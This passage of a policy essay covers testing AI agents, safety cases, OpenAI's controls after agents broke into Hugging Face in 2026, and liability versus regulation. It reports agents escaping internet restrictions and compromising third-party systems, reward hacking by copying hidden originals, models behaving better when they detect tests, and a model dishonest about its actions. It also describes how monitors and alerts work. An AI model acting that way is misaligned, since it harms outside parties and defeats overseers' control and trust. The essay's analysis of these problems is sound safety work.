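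If the company tests its agent with 300 forged invoices and the agent refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance that the agent refuses all of *n* forged invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set the upper limit for *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large *n*, that limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 refusals and no failures, the company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its agent pays no more than about one forged invoice in 100.

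To support a claim of one failure in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number to about 4.7 million. If the company handles 60,000 invoices a year, three million trials would take 50 years. A computer can run trials much faster, but they must resemble the cases the agent will meet in use. Testing the agent on three million versions of the same forged invoice would reveal little about how it handles a fraudster who first spends a month exchanging friendly e-mails. The developer may also replace the model long before the tests are complete.

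Barriers outside the model reduce the amount of testing needed. If an independent check catches 99 forgeries in 100, the agent can fail up to once in 10,000 times and the combined failure rate will still be no more than one in a million. Showing this takes about 30,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the check, all without a failure. These numbers are enough only if the two fail independently, so the company would also need evidence that they do.

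### Why learned systems are harder to test

Nobody can define a genuine invoice as completely as they can specify a car's brakes, which have to stop the car within a certain distance on a given surface. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that hazards can come from gaps in a specification as well as from faulty components. An agent can pass every test its developer thought of and still do something that nobody thought to forbid.

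A learned system can also behave very differently in another setting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems during the same test. In OpenAI's own preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. This is encouraging because better instructions are easy to provide, but it also means that a test in one setting can be a very poor guide to behavior in another.

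Engineers of self-driving cars deal with this by defining the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain roads and weather, and having it switch to a safe fallback when those conditions aren't met. The purchasing agent could likewise hold any invoice from a new supplier or in an unfamiliar currency. This is harder for a general-purpose agent, whose selling point is handling unfamiliar tasks.

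Some models can detect that they are being tested. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, three million trials without a failure show only how it behaves in tests.

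Training can create the fault that the tests are meant to find. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It is hard to separate such behaviour from the clever shortcuts that developers want their models to find, and a developer who looks only at the scores will see it as an improvement.

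Real use can also reveal failures that nobody had tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried a model designed to work for long periods and encountered new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Starting with a few users was sensible because any harm was likely to be smaller, but OpenAI still found the problems only after people had begun to use the model.

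### What training for good behaviour adds

Developers also train models to behave well, for example by rewarding honesty about what they have done and penalising unauthorised access. This training can help in cases the rules do not cover. A rule that holds invoices with new bank details will not catch a forged change of delivery address, but an agent that has learned to ask before acting on surprising changes might question both. Good training also reduces the strain on other barriers, because the agent is not trying to get around them thousands of times a day.

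Safety engineering can't yet guarantee that a model will avoid harmful actions, partly because developers train on examples and scores that capture only some of what they want. New models also don't always behave better than their predecessors. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In this case, OpenAI's tests found the problem before the model reached the public.

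OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while it is developing a model. During that stage, it depends more on restricting what the model can access and monitoring what it does.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case combines the analysis, the design and the tests into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because the purchasing agent might be safe enough for paying known suppliers but unsafe for opening new accounts.

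The company's main claim could be that the agent will not pay an account the supplier has not confirmed. It would rest on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

1. The agent cannot change the list of approved accounts. An engineer has tried to do so with the agent's credentials and failed.
2. The payment program refuses every account that is not on the list. Tests have covered each way of sending a payment.
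3. Employees really do telephone the supplier before adding an account. The company has compared a sample of changes with its telephone records.

The third claim is probably the weakest, because people skip calls when they are busy. An honest safety case would include this weakness and explain what limits the loss when someone skips a call. It would also list the changes that make the argument out of date, such as a new payment program.

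A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The risk is greatest when the people writing a safety case want a particular answer, as an AI developer with a product to release does.

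*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Two years later, OpenAI proposed something similar for its own training runs.

### OpenAI's measures after July 2026

OpenAI first restricted what its models could do during research. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also strengthened the isolation of its research systems so that one compromised program or service should not be enough to give an agent internet access.

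OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

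OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a clear improvement on the response in June, but it could still take an hour to stop an agent. The agents attacking Hugging Face averaged 320 actions an hour on 11 July, so an attack at that pace could do a lot of damage in that time. Carlucci and colleagues had raised the same concern about a 30-minute delay in their typical company. Alerts can limit harm that builds up slowly, but preventing immediate harm requires a barrier that blocks the action before it happens.

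The August controls were incomplete. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, which suggests that the company had become more willing to stop work before a small breach led to a larger one.

By November, OpenAI had decided it should train its frontier models without any live internet access. This removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, but rules out some tasks that need such access. The company also has its own models continually test the isolation, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often they will.

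### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new ways.

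The technical guidelines address several of the problems with learned systems. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, developers should clean up their training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They should also track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Otherwise, the model might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss them. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

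Other guidelines concern people. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each safety case, and the training team must respond. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Leaders' performance reviews take account of how they handle safety. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

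The dissenting report is a good defence against the complacency that undermined the Nimrod safety case, provided that its author can criticise a colleague's project without suffering for it. However, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

Zvi thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management. That seems right, because three senior executives of the same company face the same competitors and deadlines, which makes them a little like safety barriers that can fail from the same cause.

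The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and promises to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing this is the company's problem. Zvi would accept some risk of interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did so, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

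No developer can guarantee a failure rate of zero, and demonstrating even a rate of one in a million takes an enormous amount of evidence. But Heelan is right that a safety case must be able to end in a refusal. OpenAI could make this more likely by stating before each run what evidence would stop it and letting someone outside the company check whether that evidence has appeared.

Zvi also wants OpenAI to count any harmful action an agent attempts as an incident, even if a barrier stops it. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses. Blocked attempts are much more common than breaches, so by counting them the company would learn earlier which barriers its agents are testing and whether a new model tests them more often than the last one did.

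## Which approach works for which kind of harm

OpenAI chose most of the precautions it announced after July 2026 for itself, and it could drop them. Regulators can take that choice away, for example by ordering every developer to keep its hacking tests off the internet. Under liability, the company still decides how much to spend on safety engineering to avoid being sued.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between them:

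1. Who knows more about the risk? A company usually understands its own work better than an official does, and liability lets it use that knowledge. A regulator may know more if it sees incidents from many companies.
2. Can the company pay for the harm? If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and regulation has the advantage.
3. Might the company escape a lawsuit? If so, regulation again has the advantage.
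4. What does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that never cause any.

The cost difference can be large. Suppose 10,000 companies run purchasing agents, and one in 100 has a dispute each year that costs 20,000 euros in legal fees and staff time. The disputes cost 2 million euros in total. Inspecting every company once a year at 1,500 euros each would cost 15 million. Inspection would be the cheaper system only if more than 7.5 per cent of the companies had disputes. (The figures are invented.)

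The tests often give conflicting answers. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is enough by itself and that using both is generally better. Suppose a rule requires anyone whose agent edits customers' databases to make a daily backup. A company whose agent makes thousands of changes an hour should back up more often, and liability for lost data gives it a reason to. A company too poor to pay damages still has to make at least the daily backup.

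### Four harms compared

| Harm | Who knows more? | Can the injurer pay? | Might it escape suit? | Which system costs less? | Better starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken payment | The companies involved | Usually | Rarely, apart from the fraudster | Liability | Liability and contracts |
| A breach of a third party's systems | The developer | A large developer can; a hobbyist cannot | Often, if nobody traces the agent | Unclear | Both |
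| Small losses spread over millions of people | The company running the agent | Usually | Almost always | Regulation | Regulation |
| An irreversible catastrophe | The developer, but nobody knows much | No | Perhaps nobody could sue | Liability, but the saving is trivial beside the harm | Regulation |

For a mistaken payment, good records can settle most of the argument, because the bank has its own copy of the transaction, but they cannot recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn. The manufacturing company has a strong reason to be careful even without a lawsuit, since the 40,000 euros was its own. Liability matters mainly for the developer's share of the loss, which the two companies can agree on in their contract. Spending limits and telephone calls are what prevent mistaken payments, and the accounts department would know better than an inspector which suppliers need a call.

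One useful exception is that, since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer in euros, and warn the payer if it does not. The manufacturing company could not build this check itself because it cannot see who holds an account at another bank. A fraudster can still open an account under a similar name, and an agent, like a hurried employee, can ignore the warning.

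A breach of a third party's systems is harder to deal with because the victim has no contract with the developer and no say in its precautions. Hugging Face could fix its own weaknesses, but only OpenAI could have cut its agents off from the internet. Records helped once the two companies compared them. They are much less useful to a victim who does not know whose agents broke in, and the developer who does know may prefer to keep quiet. Liability therefore works best against a large developer that someone has already identified.

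A regulator does not need to understand a model's training to require that hacking tests run without internet access, or that a developer tell its victims what happened. Those two rules seem worth having as a minimum, even though the developer's better knowledge would normally count against detailed regulation here. Harder choices, such as how sensitive the monitoring should be, could stay with the developer, which would pay if it chose badly.

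Small losses can add up to a large harm that nobody takes to court. If a shopping agent steers each of 5 million customers towards a product that costs 3 euros more than necessary, together they lose 15 million euros. Each purchase looks reasonable, so the pattern would not be visible in one customer's log. If 2 per cent of them noticed and got their money back, the company would repay 300,000 euros and keep the rest. Consumer organisations in the EU can bring a single case for everyone affected, but American companies often block class actions with contracts that require individual arbitration.

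The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a similar case from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking system. An audit found that the system listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended this as "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system, and the government eventually regulated the practice.

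The company would also want to avoid most of the other harms, but it profited from that bias, which an engineer could easily have tested for. An agency that can examine a large sample of transactions and take away the whole profit is therefore more useful here than a better log for each customer or a voluntary safety team.

Accountability works least well for irreversible catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage, and compensation would not undo it. Records of near misses may help to prevent such a catastrophe, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages would make companies pay for some of those near misses. Otherwise, prevention depends entirely on engineering. Shavell likewise thinks that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained.

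The knowledge test is hard to apply in this case. Developers know more than regulators, but that knowledge offers little protection if the developer would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Suppose delaying a model for a month costs 500 million euros and a catastrophe would cost 10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 20,000. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely, so a regulator would do better to require specific barriers, such as restricted access and a tested way to stop the model, than an estimate that the developer cannot honestly supply.

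### How records, liability and engineering depend on one another

Hazard analysis starts with guesses about what an agent might do, and engineers can use logs to correct those guesses. If the manufacturing company's log shows 40 blocked payments to unapproved accounts last month, the engineers know where to look for a fault in the agent.

Safety engineering in turn gives courts a standard for judging a company. Once several developers run hacking tests without internet access, a developer that leaves the connection open looks careless. Courts can also expect a precaution before it becomes standard in the industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few other tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable because an entire industry may be slow to adopt an obvious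 precaution.

Liability can make it easier for a safety team to justify monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's, because it increases what an escaped agent could cost the company. Engineers therefore have their own reason to want agents to be traceable.

### Candid reports and the fear of lawsuits

An engineer who writes "we saw this two weeks earlier and let the test continue" has produced a useful safety report, but also evidence for anyone suing the company. Her employer's lawyers will prefer a vaguer sentence. It is unclear how much the fear of lawsuits reduces reporting at AI companies, but it gives them a reason to record less of what others most need to learn.

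American aviation dealt with a similar problem after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

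AI developers could use such a system for near misses, but anonymity would protect them less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only a handful of companies run hundreds of agents in a hacking test, so readers could often guess the source of a report. The law would have to protect the report itself. A US federal statute has done this for hospitals since 2005. It keeps their safety analyses out of most lawsuits but leaves the patient's original medical record available.

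For AI, the equivalent would be to protect the engineer's analysis but not the agent's log. A company should not be able to hide a log by attaching it to a report. Claimants would still lose the analysis, which may be the best evidence of what the company knew. It seems reasonable to accept that loss for near misses, where nobody has been hurt, but not for a break-in.

### What happened to California's liability shield

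Legislators can also reward safety engineering by protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet a standard. But a company with full protection gains nothing by doing more than the standard requires. If the standard lists ten attacks and someone discovers an eleventh, the company can wait for the next edition before defending against it. Safety practices may then improve only when a committee updates the standard.

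California's SB 813 began as this kind of bargain. Under the March 2025 draft, private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The attorney general could have removed a certifier after a system it had approved caused significant harm, but the defence would still have applied to the first victims' claims.

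The committee objected that immunity discourages careful planning and makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and that certifiers would have audited their own independence. By May, the defence had become a presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the liability protection; its text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

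| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise |
| Signed law, September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The law's final wording is much better. A company can show the court its audit, and the claimant can reply that the auditor never tested the agent with forged invoices. But an audit can also hurt the company, for instance if the auditor found a weakness that nobody fixed. Since the law does not require an audit, a company that expects a bad result can avoid a written record of it by not commissioning one.

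The law's second weakness is that it lets the company under assessment choose and pay its auditor. The company may pay market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and the auditor must be independent of the company's control. But an auditor chosen by the company may still be lenient, as auditors were in Gujarat before the reform.

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approved auditors, so courts may see few of these audits for some time. The Assembly committee describes stronger proposals elsewhere. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, would require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. A federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year.

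### The RISE Act's narrower bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a different exchange in June 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), an AI developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to do three things:

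1. Publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests, intended uses and limits.
2. Publish the model specification, which includes the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. It could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each removal in writing.
3. Tell professionals clearly how the product can fail and which uses suit it.

The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity would override ordinary claims under state law but would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

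Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. The argument has some merit because a doctor knows her patient, can reject the AI's suggestion and usually has insurance. Better documentation would also help her do her job.

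The bill goes too far, though, because its definition of "error" includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A developer could therefore know about a dangerous fault, describe it accurately and leave it in the product, unless a court considered that reckless. The doctor cannot retrain the model, and publishing the fault does not help her much if she has two minutes to check the answer. A partial defence would still encourage developers to publish faults while leaving them a reason to repair them.

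The immunity would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because no professional was serving a client. It would have covered the invoice fraud only if a professional, such as a licensed accountant, had been using the agent to pay a client's invoices. The bill went to a Senate committee in June 2025 and was still there a year later, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

### Which should come first

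The law professor Paul Ohm would start with liability. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, he praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new and complex situations. Roll Call reports that he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The strongest point in favour of his approach is that courts can begin now, without predicting how agents will fail or writing a technical standard that will soon be out of date.

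The case for liability is good for wrong payments and for break-ins by companies that can pay damages. It is weak for small losses that nobody sues over, and weakest for a catastrophe, where the first lawsuit would come too late.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives priority to rules that apply before harm occurs. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can be sold. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

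Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He says Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules because earlier safety rules might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts his plan with OpenAI's, under which evaluators could not block a release. Amodei's plan is stronger for irreversible harm, because a test does little to prevent such harm if evaluators cannot block the release.

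The required testers may be hard to find, since industry groups told California's legislators that the system for auditing AI is "virtually non-existent". A check before release also comes too late for agents that escape during development, as OpenAI's did, so a rule of this kind would have to cover training and internal tests as well.

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

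Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation". The best argument for it is that developers know their models better than officials do and can change their controls in a week. They could also try out standards before Congress makes them permanent, and the accord allows that its steps might later become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump also worries about losing ground to other countries. In May, he postponed signing an order on government review of new models because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. The order he signed in June made the review voluntary.

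Judged by Shavell's tests, the accord makes good use of the companies' knowledge and costs the government almost nothing, but it does not address companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause or that avoid being sued. It has no penalties, does not specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply, and does not cover companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. A signatory under pressure from a faster competitor could quietly do less than it agreed to.

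The promise might still gain some legal force. American law prohibits deceptive trade practices, so a company that tells its customers an independent auditor has approved its controls could face legal action if no auditor has. A vaguer statement, such as that the company takes safety seriously, would give a court very little to enforce.
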